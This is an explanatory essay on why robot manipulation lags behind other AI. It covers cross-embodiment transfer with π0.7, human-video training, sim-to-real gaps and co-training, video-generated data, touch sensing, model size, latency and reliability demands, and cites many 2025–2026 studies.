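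For comparison, Ai and colleagues asked ten of the company's most experienced operators to fold shirts by controlling the same UR5e arms remotely. The operators had an average of 375 hours of remote-control practice, but none had folded a shirt with this robot. Each had three attempts, with no warm-up, and they succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time. With only about 30 human attempts, the true rate could be 14 points higher or lower. The operators also completed slightly more of the task on average, 91 per cent against 86 per cent for the policy, and they would presumably improve with practice. The experiment shows that π0.7 can transfer a skill to a new body about as well as an expert can on a first try.

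Here a second model also generated images for the policy, showing what the shirt and grippers should look like a few seconds later. That model was trained on images and video from the web as well as on robot recordings. Success with the UR5e therefore reflects both transfer between robots and transfer from web data.

### Teaching by talking

The air fryer task described earlier shows how people can teach π0.7 a longer job by talking it through each step. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that without coaching, the robot made several false starts and completed only part of the task. After the developers trained the system on the coach's instructions, it could do the task alone about as well as it had with a coach.

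In an early test with the air fryer, BusinessGhana reports, the success rate rose from 5 to 95 per cent after the developers spent half an hour improving their explanation. The policy could evidently already make the movements, but the first wording did not trigger them. A test with poor instructions could therefore greatly underestimate what a robot has learned from its data. However, the result also shows that people still did much of the planning. According to AIChief, Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the company, told reporters that one cannot just ask the robot to make toast, but that explaining which part to open and which button to push usually works.

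Across their experiments, Ai and colleagues report success rates of over 90 per cent for many tasks in the training data and 60 to 80 per cent for unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar pairings of task and robot. They admit that they can't always tell which tasks are unfamiliar, because a large collection may contain a similar action under another label, but they argue that generalisation consists of recombining old skills anyway. That is reasonable as a point about usefulness, since an air fryer's owner doesn't care where the robot learned to open it. Whether a robot can do more than recombine what it has seen matters more for predicting progress, because if it can't, someone will still need to record every basic skill at least once.

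### When does video of people help?

If robots could learn new tasks from video of people, they would need much less robot data, which is expensive to collect. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) treated a person as one more kind of robot. They filmed people with head and wrist cameras, reconstructed their hand positions in 3D, and fine-tuned π0.5 to predict the hand movements just as it predicted a robot's movements.

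The video totalled only 14 hours. Each test included something that only the video showed. For example, the robot had to sort eggs by colour, though it had only ever packed them. The table gives success rates for the first two tasks and the percentage of objects placed correctly for the others.

| Test | Robot data only | With video of people |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar home | 32 | 71 |
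| Tidying a dresser in an unfamiliar home | 25 | 50 |
| Clearing away unfamiliar kitchen tools | 53 | 63 |
| Sorting eggs by colour | 57 | 78 |

Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) summarises this as a roughly twofold improvement. That is accurate for the spice rack and the dresser, but the gains on the other two tasks were smaller. In the egg task, the robot also learned a rule more than a movement, since it could already pick up an egg and put it in a carton.

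Kareer and colleagues then repeated the tests with policies pretrained on different fractions of the company's robot data. Adding video of people did not help policies pretrained without this data or with only a quarter of its variety of scenes and tasks, but it clearly helped those pretrained with three quarters or more. Adding data from other types of robot increased the benefit. On the egg task, more robot pretraining eventually stopped helping policies trained without the video, but kept helping those trained with it.

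Differences in the policies' internal representations probably explain this. With little robot pretraining, a policy represented human hands and robot arms quite differently, so what it learned about one did not carry over to the other. As the robot data grew more varied, the representations began to overlap. Besides recording skills, the robot data therefore let the policy learn from human data, which is cheaper.

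The same threshold may not apply to every kind of human data. GEN-1 learned almost entirely from data collected by people, with only the last hour or so of data for each task coming from a robot. But those people held pincers that resembled a robot's gripper, and pincers are probably much easier to match to a gripper than bare hands are. Recordings from the robot itself worked about as well as video of people for the eggs and the dresser, but considerably better for clearing the table.

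### Stored skills or a way of learning?

The controlled experiments support part of the knowledge view. Toyota's policies, π0.7 and the policies trained on video of people all improved when their developers kept the method fixed and added more varied data. A policy with a great deal of physical experience could also learn from one demonstration, although nobody had designed it to.

But Generalist's data produced sample efficiency, which the algorithm view says matters most. GEN-1.5 can be said to contain two learning algorithms. Its developers wrote one, which adjusts the parameters during training. The policy acquired the other from the data, and uses it to pick up a task from a demonstration. A large body of knowledge therefore seems to have produced a better way of learning, which makes it harder to treat the two views as rivals.

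Hanson could fairly claim support from this. GEN-1.5 is a far better fit than Cyc for Lenat's idea that knowledge speeds up learning. Yudkowsky could reply that a better original algorithm might have learned the same ability from much less data, as people do.

The policy may have acquired a general method of learning from demonstrations, or a demonstration may mainly help it select from a stock of nearly finished skills. If it is mainly selecting, it should fail on tasks unlike anything in its training, where a general method should still work. The demonstrations from simulation are evidence for a general method, but π0.7's lower success on unfamiliar tasks shows that prior experience still matters. To find out, Generalist could try a few hundred tasks, since ten are too few, and check whether success after one demonstration falls as the nearest training scene becomes less similar.

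The tasks were also short. If a job had five steps and the robot succeeded at each one independently 59 per cent of the time, it would complete the job only about 7 per cent of the time. At 83 per cent per step, that would rise to 39 per cent. The real figures might be higher because robots can often recover from mistakes. Still, learning one short action is far from learning to cook a meal, and it falls well short of the ten-demonstration test proposed earlier.

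It is hard to say how much of GEN-1.5's ability came from data, because its design also changed. Generalist trained the policy for over eight months, altered its architecture and algorithms along the way, and credited some of those changes with large gains. The same data with the original design might have produced a much weaker learner. The controlled experiments do not have this problem, but they showed only that more varied data makes tasks easier to learn, and none tested learning from a single demonstration.

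Finally, the companies tested their own policies on tasks they chose themselves. Blind trials, like those of Toyota and GEN-0, keep testers from favouring one policy, but the company can still choose convenient tasks. Robotics has no standard benchmark for claims of general skill, and Physical Intelligence mostly compared π0.7 with its own earlier models. Generalist has a waiting list for GEN-1.5, so more outsiders should eventually get to try it. The outside developers already using Physical Intelligence's latest models still had to record demonstrations for each new job.

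## Can simulation and synthetic data fill the gap?

Collecting data from real robots is slow, so many roboticists train robots in simulation instead. Simulated robots don't wear out or damage anything, and one graphics processor can run thousands of them at once. Simulation has worked very well for walking but much less well for handling objects. Synthetic data, meaning training data that a program or model makes, has been even more successful in Go and mathematics.

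### How does a robot learn in simulation?

A simulator computes how a robot and its surroundings move. It takes the motor commands and the current positions and speeds of all the parts, uses equations of motion to calculate the positions and speeds a few milliseconds later, and repeats. It can also draw the scene as the robot's cameras would see it. Engineers supply the shapes, masses and motor limits, and estimate properties such as friction.

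*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) describes using reinforcement learning to train walking policies for two humanoid robots, with thousands of simulated copies running on a single graphics card. Each copy received a target speed and direction, which changed every ten seconds. A fifth of the time the target was zero, so the robots also learned to stand still. Training rewarded the policy for matching the target and staying upright, and penalized it for leaning, crossing its feet or moving jerkily. An attempt ended if anything other than a foot touched the ground. After 15 minutes of training the policies could walk, and the team ran them on the physical robots.

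A few minutes of training in simulation can contain a lot of practice. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training with 4,096 simulated robots. Even at normal speed, they would together gather nearly six months of experience every hour, and simulators can run faster than real time.

A policy often does worse on the physical robot than in simulation, which roboticists call the sim-to-real gap. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, define the loss of performance as:

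G = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

J is the total reward that a policy π earns on average, with later rewards counting slightly less. The gap can be large because reinforcement learning reinforces any behavior that earns reward, including behavior that works only because of errors in the simulator. If the simulated floor has too much friction, the policy may learn a stride that makes the real robot slip.

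The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which gives each simulated copy different conditions. *MASH* (2025) varied the friction coefficient from 0.1, close to that of ice, to 1.2, more like that of rubber on dry concrete. It also multiplied the mass of each body part by 0.9 to 1.13, delayed the motors by up to 3 milliseconds and pushed the robot with up to 20 newtons of force. A policy that can walk in all these conditions will probably cope with the real floor, even if nobody has measured its friction. For policies that use cameras, developers also randomise lighting, textures and camera positions.

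OpenAI used domain randomization in 2018 and 2019 to train a robot hand to turn a block and later a Rubik's Cube. For the cube, it automatically widened the ranges of the randomized simulation settings as the policy improved, but neither project led to general dexterity.

Training in simulation still takes some real data, but nobody has to demonstrate thousands of steps by remote control. Engineers often measure the physical robot to set the simulator's masses and delays. The procedure that Aljalbout and colleagues recommend ends with testing the policy on the robot, correcting the simulator and training again.

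### Why does walking transfer better than handling objects?

*Kinematics-Aware Multi-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Force-Capable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2025) describes humanoid walking trained by reinforcement learning as mature enough for real-world use. Walking suits simulation because engineers know the robot's body, having designed it, and normally only the feet touch anything. The robot can also often correct a bad step with the next one, and a few rewards cover the whole task. In manipulation, by contrast, the robot has to touch objects that its engineers have never seen, and its success depends on how those objects respond.

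Contact is hard to simulate. Real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with speed, and two surfaces can stick, slip and separate within a moment. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that simulators save computation by reducing contact to a few points and simple friction rules, which can produce forces that would not exist in reality and grasps that fail for no physical reason. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) adds that simulated objects usually have simplified shapes, and that real motors don't deliver exactly the force a policy commands.

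Domain randomisation also helps less with grasping. To hold an object of mass m between two fingers, each finger has to press with a force of at least:

N = m·g/(2μ)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the friction coefficient. A 300-gram glass needs about 3 newtons from each finger if μ is 0.5, but about 15 if μ is 0.1. A policy trained across the whole range of friction could learn to squeeze everything with 15 newtons, which might suit the glass but would crush a strawberry. A robot can use the same cautious walk on most floors, but it has to adjust its grip to each object. To do that, it has to detect how slippery the object is, which people do largely by touch.

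Touch is even harder to simulate than movement. According to *Tactile-Guided Robot Learning* (2026), a simulator has to approximate the object's shape, friction, deformation, how force spreads and the sensor's response, and small errors in any of these can change what the robot does. *TactileLab* (2026) presents a fast simulator for soft touch sensors that assumes the sensor never slips on the object. Simulating slip detection is still an open problem, so a robot can't yet use this simulator to practise with the signal it most needs for adjusting its grip.

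Fabric causes similar trouble. *SimWeaver* (2026) explains that grippers without a sense of touch close with nearly full force, which leaves little room for several layers of cloth. In simulation, the layers may then pass through one another, producing movements that a real robot can't carry out. The system avoids this by switching off collisions between layers of cloth near the gripper. This makes the simulation more stable but less realistic where the robot holds the cloth.

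### Can simulation alone teach manipulation?

*MolmoB0T* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, is the strongest evidence against the belief, held by many roboticists, that a manipulation policy needs at least some real robot data. Its developers wrote a program that read the exact position of every simulated object, chose a grasp and calculated a path for the arm. The program recorded 1.7 million successful demonstrations with varied objects, lighting, friction and cameras. The main policy, MolmoBot, learned to imitate them from camera images, without reinforcement learning.

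On a real arm, MolmoBot succeeded in 79.2 per cent of 120 attempts to pick up objects and put them somewhere else, without any training on real robot data. π0.5, which had learned from more than 10,000 hours of real recordings, succeeded in 39.2 per cent.

*MolmoB0T* attributes this difference to the data, but the result for another of its policies suggests that the model mattered more. MolmoBot-Pi0 had the same architecture as π0 and learned only from the simulated demonstrations. It did much better than a π0 trained on real recordings, which is good evidence that the simulated data is valuable. However, it succeeded only 46.5 per cent of the time, close enough to π0.5's result that the difference could be due to chance. Most of the rise to 79.2 per cent therefore came from MolmoBot's newer base model and different design.

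MolmoBot also struggled in simulation, where the sim-to-real gap can't be the reason. Its success rate averaged 64.1 per cent across seven sets of tests in unfamiliar simulated houses, and was only 26 per cent when it had to put one object next to another. A shortage of demonstrations is a weaker explanation here than for physical robots, because the developers could generate more in simulation. It may still contribute, since success at picking up objects kept improving as they went from 10,000 to 50,000 demonstrations.

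Other simulation-trained policies have done worse on physical robots, partly because their tasks were harder. *AffordSim* (2026) reports that π0.5, fine-tuned only on simulated demonstrations, averaged 25 per cent on four tasks. It put a banana on a plate in four of ten attempts, but hung a mug on a rack in only one. In *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026), a policy trained on about 800 simulated demonstrations per task succeeded 35 per cent of the time. MolmoBot's developers left out soft objects and most tasks that depend on delicate contact, because they could not simulate them accurately. In nine attempts to open real doors, their robot grasped the handle four times and opened the door twice, though hardware faults contributed to the failures.

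Simulation is most useful for exposing a robot to many different environments. In *SimVLA*, Baik and Lee (2026) trained a two-armed mobile robot on about 2,800 hours of simulated kitchen work and 460 hours of the policy's own attempts in other simulated homes. On real tasks such as putting a bowl in a drawer, it completed 54.4 per cent of the steps. A version of π0.5 fine-tuned on 200 real demonstrations per task completed 67.8 per cent in the kitchen where the demonstrations were recorded, but only 21.3 per cent in a pantry and 29 per cent in a real home. The simulation-trained policy did about equally well in all three places. Recording demonstrations in hundreds of real kitchens might also have prevented the fine-tuned policy's drop in performance, but it would have cost far more.

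Simulators can also help developers choose between policies. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) tested five policies on the same 45 arrangements of objects, in simulation and on a real arm. Every policy scored higher in simulation, but the ranking was the same.

### What happens when developers mix simulated and real data?

Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, trained policies on both kinds of data at once. They minimised a weighted average of the policy's errors on each:

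L = α·L_sim + (1 − α)·L_real

α is the share of training examples that come from simulation. The team had 50 real demonstrations per task for a robot arm and 20 for a humanoid. They added ready-made simulated data from other tasks, simulated versions of the real tasks, or both. The table gives average success on six real tasks in per cent.

| Training data | Success |
|---|---|
| Real demonstrations only | 45.3 |
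| Real, plus ready-made simulations | 76.8 |
| Real, plus simulations of the same tasks | 81.1 |
| All three | 83.2 |

A good part of the improvement came from one task, closing a cupboard door, where success rose from 10 to 100 per cent. Excluding that task, the average still rose from 52 to 80 per cent. The simulated data also helped with unfamiliar objects, where the humanoid's success rose from 10 to 80 per cent and the arm's from 33 to 50 per cent.

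In one of the humanoid's tasks, moving a cup, success was highest, at 95 per cent, when α was 0.99. It fell to 60 per cent when Maddukuri and colleagues raised α to 0.999, so that only one training example in a thousand was real. A small amount of real data evidently helped a great deal in transferring what was learned in simulation to the physical robot.

The simulated demonstrations also depended on people. For each of the humanoid's tasks, operators recorded ten demonstrations in the simulator. A program then cut these into segments, shifted the segments to match new object positions and joined them into 1,000 demonstrations. This adds a lot of variety in object positions but no new ways of doing the task.

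Other experiments have mostly found that mixing simulated and real data helps. In *Variable-Friction In-Hand Manipulation for Arbitrary Objects via Diffusion-Based Imitation Learning* (2025), a robot hand succeeded 93.3 per cent of the time when trained on both and 73.3 per cent when trained on real data alone. Adding more real demonstrations stopped helping after about 200. But *Zero-HLM* (2026), which trained a humanoid to walk and handle objects, reports a case where policies trained on a mixture did worse than one trained on simulation alone. It suggests that differences between simulated and real images may have limited the benefit of mixing.

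### Can video models generate robot data?

A video world model generates a video of what might happen next, given a starting image and an instruction. It learns from ordinary video, so nobody has to write equations for how cloth or water moves. *DreamGen* (Jang, Ye et al., 2025) used such models to produce robot training data in four steps.

They first fine-tuned a video model on recordings of their robot, so that it learned how the robot's body moves. They then gave it a photograph of a scene and an instruction such as "pour water", and it generated a video of the robot doing this. A second model estimated from pairs of frames which motor commands would have produced the change between them. Finally, they trained a policy on the videos and estimated commands as if they were recordings from a real robot.

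The humanoid's real recordings showed it only picking up and placing objects, all in one laboratory. After Jang and colleagues trained its policy on 50 generated videos for each of 14 new actions, such as watering flowers and using a vacuum cleaner, average success rose from 11.2 to 43.2 per cent. Much of the original 11.2 per cent was partial credit for picking up the right object. In places where the robot had never been recorded, success rose from zero to 28.5 per cent.

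RT-2 learned no new movements from web images and text. Video may do better because it shows how people pour and wipe. The knowledge in DreamGen's synthetic data came largely from real internet video, and the method converted that knowledge into a form the robot could use. DreamGen still needed 2,884 real recordings to learn about the robot's body, and Jang and colleagues say doing without real data entirely remains an open problem.

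The method also has practical limits. Generating one set of 240,000 examples took 1,500 graphics processors 54 hours, or about 20 minutes of processor time per example. *RoboDream* (2026) warns that video models can change the robot's shape or bend its joints in impossible ways. *Grounded-Dreamer* (2026) notes that a convincing video may still show unreliable physics, so its system replays each generated movement in a conventional simulator and discards those that fail. This removes many errors but brings back the simulator's weaknesses in modeling contact.

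### Why are Go and mathematics different?

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) is the best-known system to have made its own training data. Its predecessor had started by imitating human games, but AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and was given only the rules. For each move, it used a neural network to estimate which moves were promising and who was winning, then searched ahead to improve on those estimates. The developers trained the network to predict the eventual winner and the moves the search favored, which in turn improved later searches. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

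This worked because the rules of Go are a perfect simulator. They determine which position follows each move and who wins. A simulated game of Go is a real game of Go, so the gap between J_sim and J_real is zero. Robotics has no such simulator, because every simulator of the physical world leaves something out.

Mathematical proof has the same advantage. A proof checker is a program that accepts or rejects a proof by applying the rules of logic to every line. Developers can have a model attempt many problems, then train it on the proofs that pass. In chemistry, getting such a clear answer may require an experiment.

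In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that he had found it with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Nobody could have read that many lines in a day, but a computer could check them, and the next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

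Claude had learned from a vast amount of human writing, so its success doesn't show that a system can do without human mathematics. AlphaGo Zero is better evidence that human examples can be unnecessary, but it needed 4.9 million games to learn, which would take a person about 560 years of continuous play at an hour per game. Playing that many games was practical because its simulator was perfect and very fast. A robot learning to fold laundry would need either a much more accurate simulator than any now available or a method that learns from far fewer attempts.

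### Levine's case for real experience

In the essay *Sporks of AGI*, Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence says he thinks that substitutes for real experience, such as simulation, video of people and handheld grippers, limit what a model can learn. A substitute teaches a useful skill only if the same behaviour would work on the real robot and the model treats the two situations as alike. More capable models are better at distinguishing the two, so less of what they learn from the substitute carries over. Engineers can hide the differences by restricting what the model sees, but the model may need that information to handle new situations. Levine therefore wants real robot data to remain the foundation, with substitutes as a supplement.

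Levine went further in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. Patel asked why simulation doesn't work better for robots when pilots learn so much from it. Levine answered that a pilot in a simulator is trying to become good at flying real aeroplanes, whereas a model trained on simulated and real data is just learning to do well at both. He also argued that experience a system makes up for itself can't teach it anything new about the world. The system can use that experience to rehearse and compare possible actions, but the information behind it comes from the person who wrote the equations, in a traditional simulator, or from recordings of the world, in a video model.

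One reader of the essay replied that the important question is how much real experience a robot needs, since tennis players can develop most of their skill through drills before they face strong opponents. Another suggested that enough domain randomisation would reduce the bias that engineers introduce, and that simulations might improve faster than models learn to tell them from reality. Levine said that many readers were evenly split between finding the essay obviously right and obviously wrong.

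MolmoBot shows that simulated robot data can be enough for simple tasks with rigid objects, although its base model had already learned about the world from real images and video. *HyperSim* (2026) compared π0 with a smaller policy that lacked π0's pretraining, after fine-tuning both on the same simulated demonstrations. π0 did 25 to 55 percentage points better on a real robot. This counts against Levine's prediction that more capable models benefit less from simulation, but it supports his claim in the interview that a model makes better use of synthetic data once it has a foundation of real data. GEN-1.5 supports the same claim, because it could follow demonstrations from a simulator after pretraining only on real ones.

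AlphaGo Zero went from random play to superhuman skill by playing against itself, though those games added no facts about Go beyond the rules. It is the clearest example of something Levine's point about information leaves out, which is that a system can become much more capable by working out the consequences of information it already has. But this helps a robot only where its simulator is accurate. If the simulator models friction incorrectly, for example, the robot will learn the wrong grip no matter how long it practises.

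On the podcast Automated, Levine said that progress depends on useful real-world data and on robots that keep improving after people start using them. His company has built its business on real robot data, so he is not neutral, but the evidence supports him on soft objects and delicate contact.

### Does a good simulator remove the need for knowledge?

A simulator contains a lot of knowledge, because people have written down the laws of motion, measured the robot and modelled thousands of cups and cupboards. If a robot learned every household chore in simulation, its developers would no longer be short of recordings, but the knowledge view could still be correct, because they would have supplied the missing knowledge as equations and measurements instead of demonstrations. Supporters of the algorithm view could say that a general learning method had turned a short description of physics into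 skill at almost any task, without anyone gathering experience of each one.

To tell whether the knowledge robots need is compact, as Yudkowsky expected, or closer to Hanson's mass of details, one would have to measure how much engineers add to the simulator for each new kind of task. If the simulator that taught a robot to walk could also teach it to knead dough and wring out a cloth with hardly any changes, the knowledge would be compact. If dough, cloth and wet glass each need their own measurements and models, handling objects is closer to Hanson's view. Walking across many kinds of ground fits Yudkowsky's view fairly well, while the special treatment that slip and fabric need in current simulators fits Hanson's.

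## What else could explain why robotics lags?

Robots may handle objects badly for reasons besides missing recordings and weak learning methods. Their hands are crude, their models are small, and their mistakes can break things. Each of these is a confounder, meaning it could cause the same lag. The more of the lag these confounders explain, the less we can learn from it about whether knowledge bottlenecks capability.

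### Do robots need a sense of touch?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), argues that robots will not become dexterous by learning from video or remote-controlled demonstrations, because these record little or nothing of what a hand feels. He points out that machine learning has succeeded most with signals that engineers already knew how to capture. Speech recognition, for example, builds on decades of work by telephone engineers, who had to find out which parts of a voice a listener needs. No one has developed a comparable technology for recording and replaying touch, so engineers don't know which parts of the signal matter.

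A human hand has about 17,000 pressure receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes a video from a Swedish laboratory in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When her fingertips are numbed, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. Most robot hands are two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. VerWey (2026) writes in *Physical AI* that touch sensors are among the few components of humanoid robots that manufacturers can't yet mass-produce.

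Brooks's argument combines two explanations. A gripper without sensors is a hardware problem, but a lack of touch recordings is a gap in data coverage, so it fits the knowledge view. The match test only partly supports him. The woman still lit the match, which suggests that touch made her faster but was not essential. But she had learned to handle matches with full feeling in her fingers, and a robot that has never felt anything might find the task much harder to learn.

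*The Missing Touch* (Kota, Reardon and Colgate, 2026) isolated the effect of touch on people operating a robot. The robot had a single finger that could move up, down and sideways. A sensor recorded where the finger was touching something, and 32 tiny inflatable domes reproduced that pattern under the operator's fingertip. The operators always felt the overall force, so only the pattern changed. Without looking, 12 people pressed one of two buttons a centimetre apart, and ten rolled a peg. The full pattern cut their average time by 46 per cent for the buttons and 33 per cent for the peg, compared with no fingertip feedback.

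Kota and colleagues then fine-tuned two copies of Physical Intelligence's policy π0.5 on the peg demonstrations. The copy trained on demonstrations with fingertip feedback succeeded in 12 of 13 attempts, and the other in 12 of 19. That difference could be due to chance, but the first copy was also 29 per cent faster, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Both policies received images from the robot's touch sensor as well as camera images, so the improvement came from better demonstrations rather than an extra sense. To isolate the effect of the robot's own sense of touch, researchers could train two policies on the same demonstrations and hide the sensor's readings from one.

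### Can a person do the job with the robot's body?

The test suggested earlier, in which a person drives the robot remotely, serves as a control for the whole body at once.

In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) compared direct handling with remote control on ten everyday tasks, including folding a towel, opening a box and scooping rice. They made 40 attempts at each task with each method, using two robot arms. The table shows total successes, and average times for two of the tasks.

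| Method | Successes in 400 attempts | Folding a towel | Pouring water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare hands | 397 | 22 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Remote control with force feedback | 360 | 198 seconds | 87 seconds |
| Remote control without force feedback | 328 | 179 seconds | 93 seconds |
| Virtual-reality controls | 309 | 234 seconds | 104 seconds |
| Remote control with learned assistance | 394 | 157 seconds | 78 seconds |

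The learned assistance came from a model trained on earlier successes and failures. When a movement looked likely to fail, the control arm guided the operator's hand towards a safer one. With this help, people succeeded almost as often as with their bare hands, so the robot's arms and hands were capable of these tasks. But the tasks still took four to nine times as long, about the same slowdown as for the autonomous robots that Rivière and Denain assessed. This suggests that much of the robots' slowness doesn't come from the policy.

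Even the robots' slowness may be due more to the controls than to the arms. *Towards Human-level Intelligence via Human-like Whole-Body Manipulation* (2025) reports that an expert using a different remote-control system took only 28 per cent longer than a person working by hand, though the task was a simple tabletop one.

Other experiments compare a policy with a person on the same robot. In *Teleopit* (2026), an operator controlling a humanoid put a bottle in a box in 96 of 100 attempts. Two policies trained on recordings of those attempts succeeded in 18 and 19 of 20, so there was hardly any gap on this simple task. Ai and colleagues found that the π0.7 policy also matched expert operators at folding shirts on an unfamiliar robot. But in *TEAR* (2026), a real robot succeeded 50 per cent of the time on its own and 90 per cent when a person took over for about a quarter of each attempt. In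 *SAPS* (2026), π0.5 was unreliable alone but succeeded 98.3 per cent of the time across three real tasks when a person corrected its movements. In these last two experiments, the robot's body was capable of the task, so better control would have prevented most of the failures.

The control is more convincing when the operator succeeds than when the operator fails. Operators have to cope with delays, awkward controls and little or no touch, so their failures may reflect the interface more than the robot. Their successes can mislead too, because an operator may see the robot directly while the policy has only its cameras. Companies also record demonstrations only of tasks that operators can do, so a control run on recorded tasks will nearly always indicate that the body is good enough. The two Robot Olympics challenges that were physically impossible for the gripper show that some failures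 do come from the body.

### Are robot models too small?

Robot models have also used very little computing power. Epoch AI found that the largest models for handling objects were typically trained with about 1 per cent of the compute of leading AI models in other fields. Some of the best-known robot models used far less. π0.5 took about 6 × 10^22 operations, a fifth as many as GPT-3 and about one eight-thousandth as many as Grok 4, a leading language model of July 2025. These figures appear to include the training of any language model inside the robot system, so even less compute went into learning to move. PaLM-SayCan, for instance, has the same figure as PaLM, the language model it was built on.

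Epoch AI concludes that compute doesn't seem to be the obstacle. That is reasonable if it means developers could obtain much more. Some of them belong to companies that train leading language models, and would presumably use more compute on robots if they expected it to help. But more compute could still help, even though nobody has used it. Data can also seem less useful than it is when the model is too small, as happened with the smallest version of GEN-0.

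A recent test of a much more powerful model gives more support to the view that robot models are too small. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra on a simulated robot, without any fine-tuning on robot data. The model chose where to move the robot's two grippers, and ordinary software worked out the joint movements. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.5 per cent of 2,100 attempts across 42 tasks, while the best of 40 policies trained for robots managed 19.3 per cent. An earlier model, GPT-5.5, had reached only 0.9 per cent with the same controls, so the large gain came from improvement in the general model.

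The average combines two very different sets of results. On open-ended tasks, such as picking up the object named in an instruction, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 31 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the best robot policy overall. On tasks requiring precision, GPT-6 Astra succeeded only 4 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for that policy. GPT-6 Astra never inserted tubes into a rack, which the policy did in 59 per cent of attempts. The comparison also favoured GPT-6 Astra somewhat, because it received a written description of each task and how it would be scored. When the team tried GPT-6 Astra on real robots, they had to stop because it repeatedly made unsafe movements and damaged equipment.

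GPT-6 Astra did worse when given a demonstration, though a strong general learner should also benefit from one. Its success rate on 340 matched attempts was 22.9 per cent without a demonstration, 17.9 per cent with one given as images and gripper positions, and 12.9 per cent with one given as text. The model may already have been able to choose the right actions and lacked only the precision to carry them out, or it may have copied positions that no longer applied. Either way, general ability seems to provide much of what is needed to choose the right action but little of what is needed to carry out a delicate one.

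GPT-6 Astra differs from the robot policies in training data and methods as well as size. A test of size alone would have to keep the robot data fixed and change only the base model. *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes such a test, with base models from 2 billion to 552 billion parameters and 5, 10, 25 or 50 demonstrations per task. It trains only the parts that produce movement, which makes the comparison clean. But this may understate the value of a large model, because policies can do much worse with a frozen image encoder, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues found.

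### How quickly does a robot have to respond?

Robot developers have a practical reason to keep models small. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, point out that ordinary cameras take 24 to 60 pictures a second. They consider 10 responses a second acceptable for a robot and 100 a second high performance. They estimate the minimum time for each step of a model's calculation as:

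t = max(F/C, M/W)

F is the number of operations in the step, and C is how many the chip can do per second. M is the amount of data the chip has to move to and from its memory, and W is how much it can move per second. The step takes as long as the slower of the two processes, computing or moving data. A model with 31 billion parameters, stored in two bytes each, requires the chip to read 62 gigabytes. A data-centre chip that reads 8,000 gigabytes a second needs about 8 milliseconds for this, but a chip with a thirtieth of that speed needs nearly a quarter of a second, which is already too slow for 10 responses a second.

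A robot's response time depends heavily on its onboard chip. *EagleVLA* (2026) reports that the robot policy π0.5 takes about 1.4 seconds per response on a Jetson Orin, a low-power computer for robots. A powerful desktop graphics card is much faster but can cut battery life to a sixth. On the newer Jetson Thor, Jiang and colleagues estimate about 53 milliseconds for the similar policy π0, assuming ideal software. VerWey considers off-the-shelf electronics more than powerful enough for most current robots. That may be true of the models robots use now, but developers chose those models partly to suit the electronics.

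Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VLALagBench*, measured how delay affects success, mostly in simulation. They tested policies that almost always succeeded when nothing moved. When the target moved at 10 centimetres a second, adding a 100-millisecond delay reduced success from 71.5 to 40.5 per cent in one task and from 86.5 to 74 per cent in another. The target moves only a centimetre during the delay, but that is enough to spoil a precise movement. Pausing to wait for the model's next response also interrupts movements that need to be continuous. Letting the robot continue its earlier plan while the model calculates recovers some of the loss.

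Delay therefore matters a great deal for catching things or taking them from a conveyor belt. When objects stay still, it mostly makes the robot slower without changing whether it succeeds. Laundry and shoelaces don't move on their own, so slow responses can't directly explain why robots fail with them. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at only 4 per cent of precision tasks even in a simulator that removed the delay by pausing while the model calculated.

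### Do robots have to meet a higher standard?

A person using a chatbot can reject a bad answer and ask for another, but if a robot working alone drops a glass, no one can undo it. A household robot that handles 50 objects a day with 99 per cent reliability makes a mistake about every two days. To make only one mistake in 200 days, it needs 99.99 per cent reliability.

That kind of reliability may require far more data. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) reports that the failure rate on three tasks fell as a power law in the amount of training data. If success rates followed the curve that Lin and colleagues fitted for placing a computer mouse, raising them from 99 to 99.99 per cent would take about 1,400 times as many combinations of objects and places in the training data.

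Precision is more expensive still. *The Curse of Precision* found that, at a given success rate, the amount of data needed followed:

log N = a + b/(P − c)

N is the amount of data needed, P is the error the task allows, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the results. As P approaches c, N grows without limit. A high standard and a shortage of data therefore overlap as explanations, since a robot may have plenty of recordings for a demonstration but far too few for unsupervised work.

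Self-driving cars show that large datasets don't guarantee quick deployment. Cars have standard controls that people operate well, the cars rarely need to touch anything but the road, and companies can record driving on every trip. Yet Waymo's cars were on public roads about 15 years before Holson could buy a ride. Safety standards explain only part of that delay, because learning methods also improved a great deal in those years. Still, the delay shows that an impressive demonstration can come many years before a working driverless service.

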